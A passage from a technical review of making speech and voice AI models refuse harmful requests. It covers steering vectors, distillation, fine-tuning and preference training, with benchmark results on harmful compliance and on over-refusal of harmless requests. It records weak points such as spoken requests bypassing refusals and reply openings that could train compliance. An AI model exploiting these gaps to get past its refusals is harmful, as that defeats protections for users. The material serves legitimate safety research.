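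Lin and colleagues ran RRS themselves on Qwen2-Audio, but with only 100 training samples. Harmful compliance barely changed on their main test set and rose from 27.5% to 38.41% on another. They attribute the poor result mainly to the small amount of training data, so it mostly shows that RRS needs more than 100 samples. SARSteer performed about as well with 10 samples as with 100, which makes it attractive to a developer with few recordings.

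SARSteer reduced harmful compliance from 62.8% to 15.2% in a version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training, but the model's balanced refusal rate reached only 58.2%. The model had not become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A steering vector is therefore a poor substitute for safety training when the backbone has had none.

### Why vectors calculated from speech failed

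Before designing SARSteer, Lin and colleagues tried two ways of calculating a vector from work on text models, and applied both to the states of spoken questions. One vector is the average harmless state minus the average harmful state. The other uses only harmful questions, and is the average state of those the model refused minus the average state of those it answered. The table gives harmful compliance when they added each vector.

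| Model | No vector | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% |

The researchers conclude that speech states are unsuitable for safety steering. They found that in text, harmful and harmless questions have similar states in the early layers and separate later. In speech, the two groups are far apart at every layer, which in their view leaves no usable path between them. On a standard measure of similarity between sets of states, where 1 is a perfect match, the harmful and harmless groups scored 0.67 in text and 0.06 in speech.

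A simpler explanation for the "harmless minus harmful" results is that the vector points away from refusal. A safe model refuses harmful requests, so a refusal direction leads from harmless states toward harmful ones, and subtracting harmful from harmless reverses it. In the two-dimensional example, adding this vector would shift the burglary question by a multiple of (−3, −4), further from refusal. If the paper's formula matches the code that the team ran, the sharp rise in harmful compliance suggests that the vector did affect refusal, but in the wrong direction.

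The "refused minus answered" vector points toward refusal, yet harmful compliance rose in four of the five models, possibly because of the two groups of questions used to compute the vector. Qwen3-Omni answers so few harmful questions that its answered group, drawn from 100 questions, may have contained fewer than ten. The groups can also differ in subject. If a model refuses questions about drugs and answers questions about fraud, the vector will partly represent the difference between drugs and fraud.

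Foo and Lee had more success with speech. When they added their speech-derived direction, harmful minus harmless, to harmless spoken requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal margin rose by 7.24. They didn't test whether this also makes the model refuse harmful requests more often in full replies, which is what a developer needs. Still, their result makes it unlikely that speech states are generally unusable for steering. Repeating the "harmless minus harmful" experiment with the sign reversed would help settle the question.

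### Text refusal directions in image and video models

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) calculated refusal directions only from typed requests and applied them to models that take images and video and answer in text. This doesn't contradict the failures in speech, because the vectors that failed there came from recordings. SARSteer's vector also depends on text, but calculating it requires running the model on harmful recordings.

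In preliminary tests on three models, steering along the text direction made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers. At some layers it also caused severe over-refusal. Gemma 3, Google's open model, refused 96.4% of safe images when steered at layer 10. The researchers found that the states of both safe and unsafe images pointed partly along the refusal direction. Steering amplified this shared part, which pushed safe images toward refusal too.

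Their method, MARS, corrects for this without any unsafe images. It averages the states that randomly coloured images produce and subtracts this average from the state of each new input. If the result points toward refusal, MARS pushes it further in that direction, by no more than its distance to the nearer of the two text averages. Otherwise, MARS does nothing. It also uses text data to choose which layer to steer. D'Incà and colleagues report that MARS increased Qwen3-VL's refusals by 59.4% on a test of video jailbreaks.

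MARS protects harmless inputs better than SARSteer does because it can leave a request alone. Someone adapting it to speech could replace the coloured images with recordings of neutral sentences, so that the average captures what all speech has in common. The close match between text and speech directions in Qwen2.5-Omni is a reason to try this, but success with images doesn't show that it would work for speech.

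### SEA trains on text and synthetic inputs

A developer may have plenty of written safety data but no harmful recordings. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing recordings with synthetic embeddings, which are vectors that take the place of encoded speech, images or video. An optimisation procedure adjusts these vectors directly, so no one has to record or synthesise any sound. The developer then trains the model on the vectors together with the written safety data.

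*SEA* reports good safety results for models that take images, video and speech, but describes the method as a preliminary exploration that used only two samples to optimise the embeddings. The artificial vectors may differ from anything a real voice would produce, in which case the model could learn to refuse inputs it never receives. A test with real harmful recordings would show whether this happens.

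Yang and colleagues criticise SEA for lowering speech chat scores on Air-Bench, but they do so in one sentence, without figures, and didn't test SEA themselves. Lu and colleagues discuss the quality of the embeddings and the focus on safety alone as limitations, but don't mention chat quality. A developer considering SEA should therefore measure chat quality before and after training.

### Using these methods in a model that speaks

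Lin and colleagues deliberately leave out an audio decoder and define their models' output as text. The results for RRS and the refusal margins are also based on text, even for Qwen2.5-Omni, which can speak. SEA relies on written safety data, so it doesn't train a model to speak its refusals.

Changing the backbone's states could affect the voice as well as the words. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni would give its Talker representations unlike those it was trained on, so the Talker might mispronounce a refusal or say something else. The risk is lower in Qwen3-Omni because its Talker does not use the representations of text. In PRIME-Speech, steering at or before the layer that feeds the audio branch would change that branch's input.

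RRS and SARSteer both measure the model's state at the last position of a request, just before the reply begins. Moshi has no marked end of a turn, so a developer applying either method would first have to decide at which time step to measure the state and how long to steer it.

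## Teaching spoken replies to copy text refusals

RRS and SARSteer act on the states inside the backbone. A developer can also train the speech model on replies from a text model or its training data. In output distillation, the text model reads the transcript of a recording, and the speech model learns to match the text model's token probabilities when given the audio. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer rewords written refusals for speech, converts them to audio with a synthesiser, and trains the speech model to give them in reply to harmful requests.

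Like matching internal states, distillation can pass on only the refusals that the text model already has.

### The distillation loss

At each position in a reply, both models give a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the positions:

L_distil = Σᵥ P_text(v) × ln [ P_text(v) / P_speech(v) ]

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two ways to open a reply to the burglary question, a refusal and an answer. The text model puts 0.95 on refusing and the speech model puts 0.40 on it. The loss is then

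0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.60) = 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 nats

The loss is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training raises the speech model's probability of refusing to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.02. At 0.99 the loss rises to 0.04, because the speech model now refuses more readily than the text model does. The loss works the same way on harmless requests. If the text model refuses the door-lock question with probability 0.02 and the speech model with probability 0.20, the loss is 0.15, and reducing it also reduces over-refusal.

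Supervised fine-tuning has no such balancing point. Its loss on a wanted refusal is −ln(p), where p is the probability of that refusal. The loss is 0.92 at p = 0.40 and keeps falling until p reaches 1, so only the harmless examples in the training data keep the model from refusing too much.

### DiVA and the refusals it kept

In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, Held, Li and colleagues (2024) built DiVA, a speech-to-text model, on a frozen Llama 3. They trained its speech parts on about 3,500 hours of volunteers reading sentences aloud, paired with transcripts. Llama 3's response to each transcript served as the target, so nobody had to write example answers.

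Calculating the full KL divergence over a large vocabulary is slow, so DiVA's training instead reduces the distance between the model's last internal states for speech and for text. DiVA uses Llama 3's frozen output layer to convert this state into token probabilities, so if speech and text produce the same state, they also produce the same probabilities. The training compares the states only for the first token of the reply, which suits refusals well because that token often determines whether a model refuses.

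Held and colleagues added a second loss that pulls the speech vectors toward the transcript's vectors at the backbone's input. Without it, the model replied directly to the speech instead of following written instructions. When told in writing to translate a recording, it used the right language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full DiVA. This could matter for safety because the system prompt that restored refusals in Roh and colleagues' experiments was also a written instruction.

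The refusal results come from *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for voice assistants. Its safety test uses the 520 AdvBench requests, read aloud by a Google speech synthesiser. An evaluator checks the model's text output for fixed refusal phrases, even when the model can also speak.

| Model | Type | Refused, typed | Refused, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | Speech-to-text | 99.23% | 98.27% |
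| Qwen2-Audio | Speech-to-text | 96.73% | 96.73% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Speech-to-speech | 98.46% | 11.35% |
| Mini-Omni | Speech-to-speech | 86.35% | 37.12% |
| Mini-Omni2 | Speech-to-speech | 92.88% | 57.50% |
| Whisper and Llama 3.1 | Cascade | 96.54% | 98.08% |

DiVA refused only five fewer requests in speech than in text, although its training recordings were ordinary read sentences. LLaMA-Omni, which is built on a similar Llama model, lost nearly all its refusals when the requests were spoken. The comparison favours distillation but doesn't isolate its effect, because LLaMA-Omni's training also tuned the language model, while Held and colleagues kept DiVA's frozen.

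DiVA's refusals carried over to speech much better than its knowledge did. On one set of multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 63% in text to 26% in speech, about the level of guessing. Those questions last 24 seconds on average, compared with 5 for the harmful requests. A model may also need only the gist of a request to refuse it. A model that relies on the gist may also refuse harmless requests that sound similar, which VoiceBench doesn't test.

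Distillation also passes on the text model's faults. Llama 3 tends to label even very serious text as humorous, and DiVA answered "yes" to more than 90% of questions about whether a recording was meant to be funny. A text model's tendency to over-refuse would presumably carry over too.

### Distilling a model that already refuses

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (not the Freeze-Omni team), measured refusals before and after distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni to follow the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 45,000 spoken questions, and in one version also on 22,000 typed ones. Their loss combines ordinary fine-tuning with the KL divergence:

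L = L_fine-tuning + 0.5 × τ² × L_distil, with τ = 2

Dividing the models' raw token scores by the temperature τ flattens the resulting probabilities. In the two-option example, the text model's 0.95 becomes 0.81 and the speech model's 0.40 becomes 0.45. This gives unlikely tokens more weight but also shrinks the gradients, which the factor τ² offsets.

The next table converts their percentages into counts. All the requests were spoken AdvBench requests, and the scores are for written answers.

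| Training of Qwen2.5-Omni | Refused, out of 520 |
|---|---|
| None | 519 |
| Answers from the dataset | 513 |
| Answers from the dataset, plus KL | 519 |
| Answers written by the text model | 516 |
| Answers written by the text model, plus KL | 517 |
| Answers written by the text model, spoken and typed questions | 516 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers reduced refusals by six out of 520, and adding the KL term prevented that drop. A difference of six could be chance. The experiment also couldn't show that distillation restores refusals, because Qwen2.5-Omni already refused all but one of the spoken requests before training. The text model refused slightly fewer typed requests (514), so there was nothing to gain by copying it. The study reports no over-refusal test.

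### Letting the speech model write the reply

The methods so far train the speech model to continue replies from a dataset or from the text model. In use, it has to continue its own words, and an early mistake may put it in a situation that training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the speech model write the reply during training while the text model scores each token.

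*X-OPD* (2026) scores a token by the log of its probability under the text model minus the log of its probability under the speech model. In the burglary example, opening with a refusal scores ln(0.95 / 0.40), or +0.86, and opening with an answer scores ln(0.05 / 0.60), or −2.48. The speech model answers 60% of the time, so its average score is −1.14.

With the sign changed, this average is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models in the loss. *CORD* (2026) minimises the reverse divergence directly, and its teacher is the same model reading the question as text. The paper's reason is that reverse KL concentrates on the tokens that are likely under the text version. For refusals, reverse KL also penalises this error more heavily, at 1.14 nats instead of 0.70, because the speech model gives a high probability to something the text model would almost never say.

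On-policy distillation could teach the speech model to comply with harmful requests, because the text model scores each token after reading what the speech model has already written. If the reply begins "Sure, the first step is", the text model may continue the instructions instead of stopping, and training would then reward the speech model for doing the same. Before using this method on harmful requests, a developer should test how the text model continues openings like this.

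The published aim of these methods is to transfer general ability. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes on-policy distillation from a frozen text model to pass on reasoning and instruction following. Training uses both spoken and typed versions of each input to reduce the loss of the model's text ability. Recovering refusals the same way would probably require including harmful requests in the training recordings.

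### Distillation into a model that speaks

DiVA answers in text, and Wang and colleagues scored only text. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) describe their work as the first distillation of a text language model into a speech-to-speech one. Their model, TGSLM, listens to a recording and then alternates between writing a word and speaking it. Because TGSLM writes each word, the KL loss can pull its prediction of each written token toward that of the text model, which reads the true transcript.

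They tested factual knowledge by transcribing the audio, so the result covers speech. Distillation improved factual knowledge, but a large loss remained. Their largest version correctly completed 37.9% of a set of factual sentences in at least one of five attempts, compared with 86.6% for its text backbone in writing. They also checked whether copying a text-only teacher made the model less responsive to the emotion in a voice. The emotion of its continuations matched the speaker's 57.7% of the time without distillation and 57.4% with it.

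Chou and colleagues used base models and left instruction training for later, so there were no trained refusals to copy. They did not test refusals or over-refusal. No one has yet measured how well distilled refusals carry over to audio.

Speaking can also affect what a model writes. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares how accurately a model's text answers the same spoken questions when it only writes and when it also speaks. To narrow the gap, the method trains the speaking mode to match the frozen model's text-only mode. If the gap extends to refusals, a safety test with speech output switched off will overstate how often the assistant refuses when it speaks. Testers can avoid this by collecting the text while the model is speaking.

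### Voiced refusals as training targets

For supervised fine-tuning, developers usually make spoken data from written data. *InteractiveOmni* (2025) describes converting written questions and answers into speech with a synthesiser, then adding more colloquial conversations, for about 11,000 hours in total. That data was not for safety, but refusals can go through the same steps:

1. Collect harmful requests with written refusals, and harmless requests that resemble them with helpful answers.
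2. Reword both sides for speech. A refusal with a heading and five bullet points might become "I can't help you get into someone's house. If you're locked out of your own, a locksmith can help."
3. Voice the conversations, transcribe them with a recogniser, and discard any whose words have changed.
4. Mix them with ordinary conversations and train the model to produce the assistant's side.

The training target depends on the model's design. If a separate decoder voices finished text, the target can be text alone. A model like Moshi needs both text and audio tokens, placed at the right time steps. These timed examples show the model when a refusal should begin, so the method avoids a problem with RRS and SARSteer, which depend on detecting where the user's turn ends.

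### NemotronLabs VoiceChat

The largest published example is NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), an open speech-to-speech model that listens while it talks. Its backbone is Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Base, a base model, so NVIDIA had to teach it to refuse. Every 80 milliseconds, the speech encoder passes one vector to the backbone, which predicts either a text token for the reply or padding if the assistant should stay silent. A separate 977-million-parameter decoder turns the text into sound.

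NVIDIA first trained the backbone on written passages that it had split into sentences, dealt out alternately to a "user" and an "agent", and voiced. It lists no safety data at this stage. The refusals came in the second stage, supervised fine-tuning on the following mix:

| Purpose of the data | Sampling weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping earlier abilities | 0.55 | 46.8% |
| Conversation | 0.28 | 23.8% |
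| Using external tools | 0.305 | 26.0% |
| Safety | 0.04 | 3.4% |

The safety set contained about 48,000 spoken conversations, or 1,100 hours. NVIDIA took most of its fine-tuning data from the text model's own training data and converted it to speech.

Only the backbone, which produces text, learned from these conversations, because the loss on audio had a weight of zero. It learned to write refusals at the right moment. NVIDIA trained the speech decoder separately to read out whatever text it receives. In tests on audiobook sentences rather than refusals, the decoder's word error rate with unfamiliar voices was 2.0% in the first turn and 2.2% in the fourth.

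VoiceChat refused all 520 spoken AdvBench requests in VoiceBench. Moshi refused 44.2% of them, and PersonaPlex, another model that listens while it talks, refused only 8.1%. NVIDIA considers VoiceChat's result consistent with its safety data, which seems right for a model that started without safety training, but it did not report results for a version trained without that data. The conversation data also included 37,000 conversations labelled "VoiceBench-targeted", whose contents NVIDIA doesn't describe. AdvBench is part of VoiceBench, so these conversations may include similar requests. If they do, the perfect score is weaker evidence that VoiceChat refuses other kinds of harmful requests.

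NVIDIA warns that VoiceChat's safety may be weaker than its underlying text model's. The warning calls that model Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, but the architecture description includes "Base" in the name, so the warning may refer to the finished chatbot rather than the version NVIDIA started from. There are no refusal rates for either text model to compare with VoiceChat's.

NVIDIA reports no over-refusal test either, although *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) had already provided one for audio models, with 3,000 recordings that only seem harmful. VoiceChat doesn't refuse everything, since it averages 55.1 out of 100 across VoiceBench. But ordinary trivia and chat don't show whether it refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

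This leaves open a disagreement about supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues, who developed RRS, argue that it struggles to make audio models safer without also making them over-refuse, and in their test it made Qwen2.5-Omni comply more often. But they used only 1,400 examples on a model that had already had safety training, while NVIDIA started from a base model and used 48,000 examples within a much larger mix. VoiceChat's results show that fine-tuning can produce a very high refusal rate, but not whether it can do so without causing over-refusal.

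### What zero failures in 520 can show

A perfect score does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, and each request is an independent draw, the probability of seeing no failures in 520 is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.0057

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.57%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests, which here gives 0.58%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

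The 0.6% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, which are direct, about 12 words long and read by a synthetic voice. If many of them are variations on the same few ideas, the test contains fewer than 520 independent samples and the limit should be higher. Because the evaluator checks only for refusal phrases, the calculation gives no upper limit for the harmful compliance rate.

### Stock phrases and too much safety data

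Written refusals tend to suit a screen better than speech. A synthesiser may read their formatting aloud, and a user who interrupts a long apology might never hear that the assistant has declined. Rewording the refusals solves this, but tests may then fail to recognise them. For example, "That's one I'm going to leave alone" is a clear refusal when spoken, but an evaluator that searches for "I cannot" would miss it. Developers who reword their refusals should have a person or a language model judge the replies.

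The wording also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on stock refusal statements with training on replies that only give the reason for declining. These are its results for Llama-3.1-8B, a text model, on harmless XSTest requests that sound dangerous:

| Safety examples | Answered after stock refusals | Answered after reasons only |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% |
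| 512 | 32% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% |

Compliance with AdvBench requests stayed at 3% or lower in every case, so the extra stock refusals added almost no safety, and they made the model far less useful. Combining a stock refusal with a reason was little better, at 36% to 39% for the three smaller amounts. The stock phrase therefore seems to cause most of the loss in usefulness. No comparable experiment exists for speech, but a short spoken reason would be easy to try.

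*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work on text models in which training data with about 5% refusal examples was often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. VoiceChat's 3.4% is close to that share. The number of examples may matter too, and 48,000 is far more than the 2,048 in the table. A developer can start with a small share of safety data and raise it in steps, stopping when the refusal rate on harmful requests levels off or over-refusal starts to climb.

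### Refusals tied to one voice

If one synthetic voice reads all the harmful requests in the training data and other voices read the harmless ones, the model can learn to refuse requests because of the voice rather than the content. It would then do well on a test with the same voice, but answer harmful requests from real people and refuse harmless ones from anyone who sounds like the synthesiser. Using the same set of voices for both kinds of request prevents this.

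Tests with synthetic voices can overstate a model's performance even without this mistake. Chen and colleagues gave six assistants the same everyday questions in real and synthetic recordings, and all six gave better answers to the synthetic ones. VITA showed the largest difference, scoring 3.21 out of 5 on synthetic speech and 2.15 on real speech. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with harmful requests.

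NVIDIA added noise, room echo and microphone effects to much of VoiceChat's training audio. This should help with poor recordings, but it adds no new speakers, and NVIDIA doesn't say how many voices the safety set includes. Distillation has an advantage here because it can use any transcribed speech. DiVA's recordings, for example, came from 93,725 people using their own devices. A developer who fine-tunes on synthetic refusals can at least keep several voices out of training for testing and have a few volunteers read some of the harmful and harmless test requests. If refusals drop for the new voices while the transcripts stay accurate, the training data needs more speakers.

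## Preference training on safe and unsafe spoken replies

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference training also gives a model examples of replies to avoid. These can be the model's own replies, so a developer can train against its real failures. Wu and colleagues' work on Moshi is the main published test of this method in a model that speaks.

### What a spoken preference pair contains

A pair consists of a context and two possible replies. For the burglary request, the context is the conversation up to the end of the user's question. The preferred reply is the refusal and the rejected reply is the offer of burglary tips.

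Moshi listens while it speaks, so each reply includes the user's audio from the same period as well as Moshi's own text and audio streams. The user's audio is often silent. The model receives it as input during training but doesn't have to predict it.

Both replies to the burglary request last about nine seconds. At 12.5 time steps per second, each contains about 112 text-stream positions, many of them padding, and about 900 audio tokens.

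### The DPO loss

DPO computes this loss for each pair:

L = −ln σ( β × ln [π(safe | x) / π_ref(safe | x)] − β × ln [π(unsafe | x) / π_ref(unsafe | x)] )

- x is the context.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply.
- π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, saved before preference training.
- Each logarithm, or log ratio, is positive if the reply has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely.
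- β, the strength, multiplies both log ratios. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to bring the loss close to zero, so the model tends to stay closer to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two copies are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, for every pair. The loss falls as the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one.

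The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens, and small changes add up in long replies. Suppose a 20-token safe reply has a log ratio of +2, a 60-token unsafe reply has a log ratio of −3, and β is 1. The difference is 5 and the loss is about 0.007, so this pair has little further effect on training. Yet the average token has become only about 11% more likely in the safe reply and about 5% less likely in the unsafe one.

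Length-normalized DPO divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the reply:

L = −ln σ( (β / length of safe reply) × log ratio of safe reply − (β / length of unsafe reply) × log ratio of unsafe reply )

In the example, the difference is now 2/20 + 3/60 = 0.15, and the loss is 0.62. This is still close to 0.69, so training continues to push the replies apart. Each token of the short refusal also has three times the weight of a token in the longer unsafe reply, which could help because spoken refusals tend to be short.

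### Turning conversations into pairs

Wu and colleagues let many people talk freely with Moshi, asking them only to avoid sharing personal information. They transcribed the users' speech, recorded the time of each word and then discarded the users' audio for privacy.

Mistral Large 2, a text model, judged each of Moshi's turns on helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, tone, interruptions and failure to respond. The tone category included overly defensive replies, where Moshi refused too often, so some preference pairs may have trained it against over-refusal.

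When the judge found a problem with the content of a reply, Mistral wrote a better one, changing the original as little as possible if it was worth keeping. Text models are unreliable judges of timing, so the researchers also used a program to detect interruptions and long silences. If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred reply began after the user finished and could use the same words as the original. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral wrote an answer.

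A synthesiser then recreated the users' speech, placing each word at its original time, and spoke the new replies in Moshi's voice. This produced 154,301 pairs with distinct contexts. About 57% had only a timing problem, 20% only a content problem and 23% both. The researchers trained their final model on a smaller mix of 93,490 pairs, 73% of which had a content problem.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs contrasted a refusal with harmful help. Safety was one of seven categories and users chose their own topics, so such pairs may have been a small minority.

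### Why the loss covers only text tokens

Wu and colleagues first included both text and audio tokens in the loss, but training became unstable and the model performed poorly. The table shows the results of several versions. The first column averages three tests of factual knowledge. ALERT tests responses to harmful requests, and XSTest measures how often the model correctly refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Higher scores are better.

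| Preference training | Factual questions | ALERT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| Text tokens only | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 |
| Text and audio, as separate losses | 35.3 | 81.6 | 58.2 |
| Text and audio, in one loss | 35.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Text, plus ordinary next-token training on audio | 34.3 | 84.3 | 72.2 |

When the preference loss included audio tokens, Moshi did worse on factual questions and XSTest than it had before training. Wu and colleagues chose the preferred replies for their words and timing, so those replies didn't necessarily sound better. They suggest that training on the audio could therefore teach the model to favour accidental differences in sound. Audio tokens also outnumber text tokens eight to one, but using separate losses for audio and text did not solve the problem.

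Ideally, the loss would use the probability of the text averaged over all the ways of speaking it, but there are far too many to compute. Wu and colleagues instead use the probability of the text given the particular audio in the pair:

π_text(reply | x) = π(text | x, Moshi's audio, user's audio)

This replaces π in the length-normalized loss. The text stream contains padding when Moshi isn't speaking, so a loss on text can still teach it when to talk.

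Other teams also had better results when they left audio tokens out of the loss. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes StepFun's speech-to-speech model, which alternates between text and audio tokens. When StepFun applied DPO to all the tokens, the speech and text no longer matched in some replies, so it removed audio tokens from the loss. Human raters scored the model on skills such as role-playing and emotional speech, but StepFun reports no test of refusals or over-refusal.

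### Results in spoken replies

Wu and colleagues scored transcripts of Moshi's audio, so their results cover the words it spoke. They used a classifier called WildGuard to classify each reply to a safety test as a refusal or not. They also trained a second version of Moshi, with a different voice, on the preference pairs they had made for the first.

| Measure | First voice | Second voice |
|---|---|---|
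| Web Questions | 25.8 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 29.0 |
| LLaMA-Questions | 60.3 → 62.3 | 62.3 → 60.3 |
| TriviaQA | 22.1 → 25.4 | 22.6 → 25.3 |
| ALERT | 80.0 → 85.3 | 78.2 → 87.2 |
| XSTest | 61.8 → 70.4 | 54.1 → 67.1 |
| Word error rate | 5.70% → 4.89% | 3.78% → 5.88% |

For the first voice, Moshi's scores rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points on the two safety tests and 3.1 points on the three sets of factual questions, so it became safer without losing measured knowledge. It still failed about 15% of ALERT. Its score improved most on requests about kidnapping, by 24.3% relative to the original score, but fell slightly on requests about drugs other than cannabis, to only about 0.6 out of 1.

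Wu and colleagues report only a combined XSTest score, which counts both answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones as errors. The score therefore doesn't show whether over-refusal rose or fell. On a hypothetical test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a model that refuses 60 of the harmful ones and answers 80 of the harmless ones scores 70%. A model that refuses 95 and answers 45 also scores 70%, but it would be far more frustrating to use because it refuses 55 harmless requests instead of 20.

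The second voice gained 11.0 points in safety, but its speech matched its text less well after training. Although the loss used only text tokens, Moshi predicts text partly from the audio it has already produced, and the audio in the training pairs was in a different voice. Early experiments suggested that training could fail if the two voices were very different. A developer who changes an assistant's voice should therefore synthesise the preferred replies again in the new voice.

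### Pairs about silence brought most of the improvement

Wu and colleagues also trained separate models on each kind of pair. The last column shows how long Moshi talked, measured by the number of words it produced before reaching 20 padding tokens.

| Training pairs | Number | Factual questions | ALERT | XSTest | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 20.8 |
| Better content | 30,045 | 36.7 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 26.5 |
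| Waiting instead of interrupting | 16,177 | 37.2 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| Answering instead of staying silent | 72,223 | 39.4 | 84.5 | 69.8 | 88.5 |
| All pairs with distinct contexts | 154,301 | 39.8 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 51.4 |

The content pairs most resemble a refusal paired with harmful advice. Training on them alone left the ALERT score unchanged and lowered the XSTest score by 6.4 points. Training only on pairs in which Moshi had wrongly stayed silent improved both scores and produced nearly all of the final model's safety gain.

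Wu and colleagues don't explain this result. The original Moshi may have often stayed silent during the safety tests, and training may have turned some of those silences into clear refusals or answers. Another possibility is that the silence pairs contained many refusals, since Mistral wrote the missing answers. There were also more than twice as many silence pairs as content pairs. Counting refusals, harmful answers and silences separately would help distinguish these explanations.

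Until someone does this, the study is good evidence for preference training on a broad mix of conversational failures, but much weaker evidence for training only on safe and unsafe replies.

### Effects on timing and conversation

The silence pairs also made Moshi talk much more. Adding pairs about interruptions barely reduced the word count, from 88.5 to 87.0. Wu and colleagues' final mix contained fewer silence pairs, which reduced the count to 51.4. They still used a padding multiplier in live conversations, presumably to make Moshi pause more.

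The choice of loss also affected how long Moshi talked. Ordinary DPO raised the average safety score by 4.5 points, about two thirds of the gain from length-normalized DPO, while the word count rose only from 20.8 to 24.1. However, it hardly improved factual answers. With length-normalized DPO, raising β from 0.3 to 2.0 increased the average safety score from 77.8 to 79.3 and lowered the word count to 34.5, but also lowered the score on factual questions by one point. A developer mainly concerned with safety might prefer a β of 2.0 to the 0.3 used in the final model.

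Speakers talked with versions of Moshi from before and after preference training, on topics that included unsafe requests. If Moshi refused, they could try to talk it into complying. Annotators then read transcripts and rated 99 conversations with each version. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version scored higher for coherence, engagement and relevance. In conversations of about 90 and 120 seconds, it also scored higher for engagement, but the other ratings were mixed. Wu and colleagues think those ratings were mixed because most of their preference pairs corrected the first bad reply in a conversation.

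The annotators also marked unsafe sentences, but the paper gives no results for these. Those results would have shown whether Moshi kept refusing when pressed.

Test scores did not reveal every problem. A version trained only on content pairs sometimes produced noise when the user was silent. Training for too long could also make a model worse, and some runs peaked about 30% of the way through the data. A developer should therefore talk with each saved copy as well as test it.

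### What a text-only loss leaves untrained

A loss on text tokens does not directly train Moshi's Depth Transformer, which produces the audio, although it does change the internal states that the Depth Transformer receives. The model could therefore learn to write a good refusal without learning to speak it clearly or in a suitable tone.

The word error rate for the first voice fell slightly after training, which is reassuring, but it is an average over all replies and doesn't measure tone. If Moshi refused in a laughing voice, the refusal would still count as a good reply in every test Wu and colleagues ran.

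The researchers told Mistral to write preferred replies that were very informal and "a bit funny and cheerful". That tone may suit a conversation about films, but it would be a poor way to answer someone who asks about suicide. The annotators worked from transcripts, so nobody listened to the replies to judge whether their tone was appropriate.

Training on the preference pairs can't teach Moshi to respond to the user's voice, because the synthesiser kept the timing of the original speech but not its emotion or the speaker's identity. Matching speech to text can't teach this either.

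### Separate preferences for words and sound

Arora, Tian and colleagues found a way to include audio in preference training in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Findings of ACL 2026). They trained speech-to-speech models on four separate sets of preference pairs, so that each pair taught one quality. Most of their tests used a model that takes turns with the user and writes its reply before speaking it.

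The model generated ten written replies for each turn in a collection of telephone conversations, and a text model judged their coherence and relevance. DPO then trained the model on pairs of these replies, using only the text. Text-only DPO worked better and more reliably than versions that included the speech, as Wu and colleagues had found with Moshi.

The model then spoke each written reply ten times. For each pair on audio quality, clarity or emotion, the researchers chose two recordings of the same text, so training could improve the speech without rewarding a change of words. In the table, lower word error rates and emotion ranks are better.

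| Quality | Pairs | Measure | Before | Trained on this quality alone | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 51,100 | Judge's score | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Audio quality | 32,000 | Automatic naturalness score | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Clarity | 61,000 | Word error rate | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Emotion | 21,600 | Average rank | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

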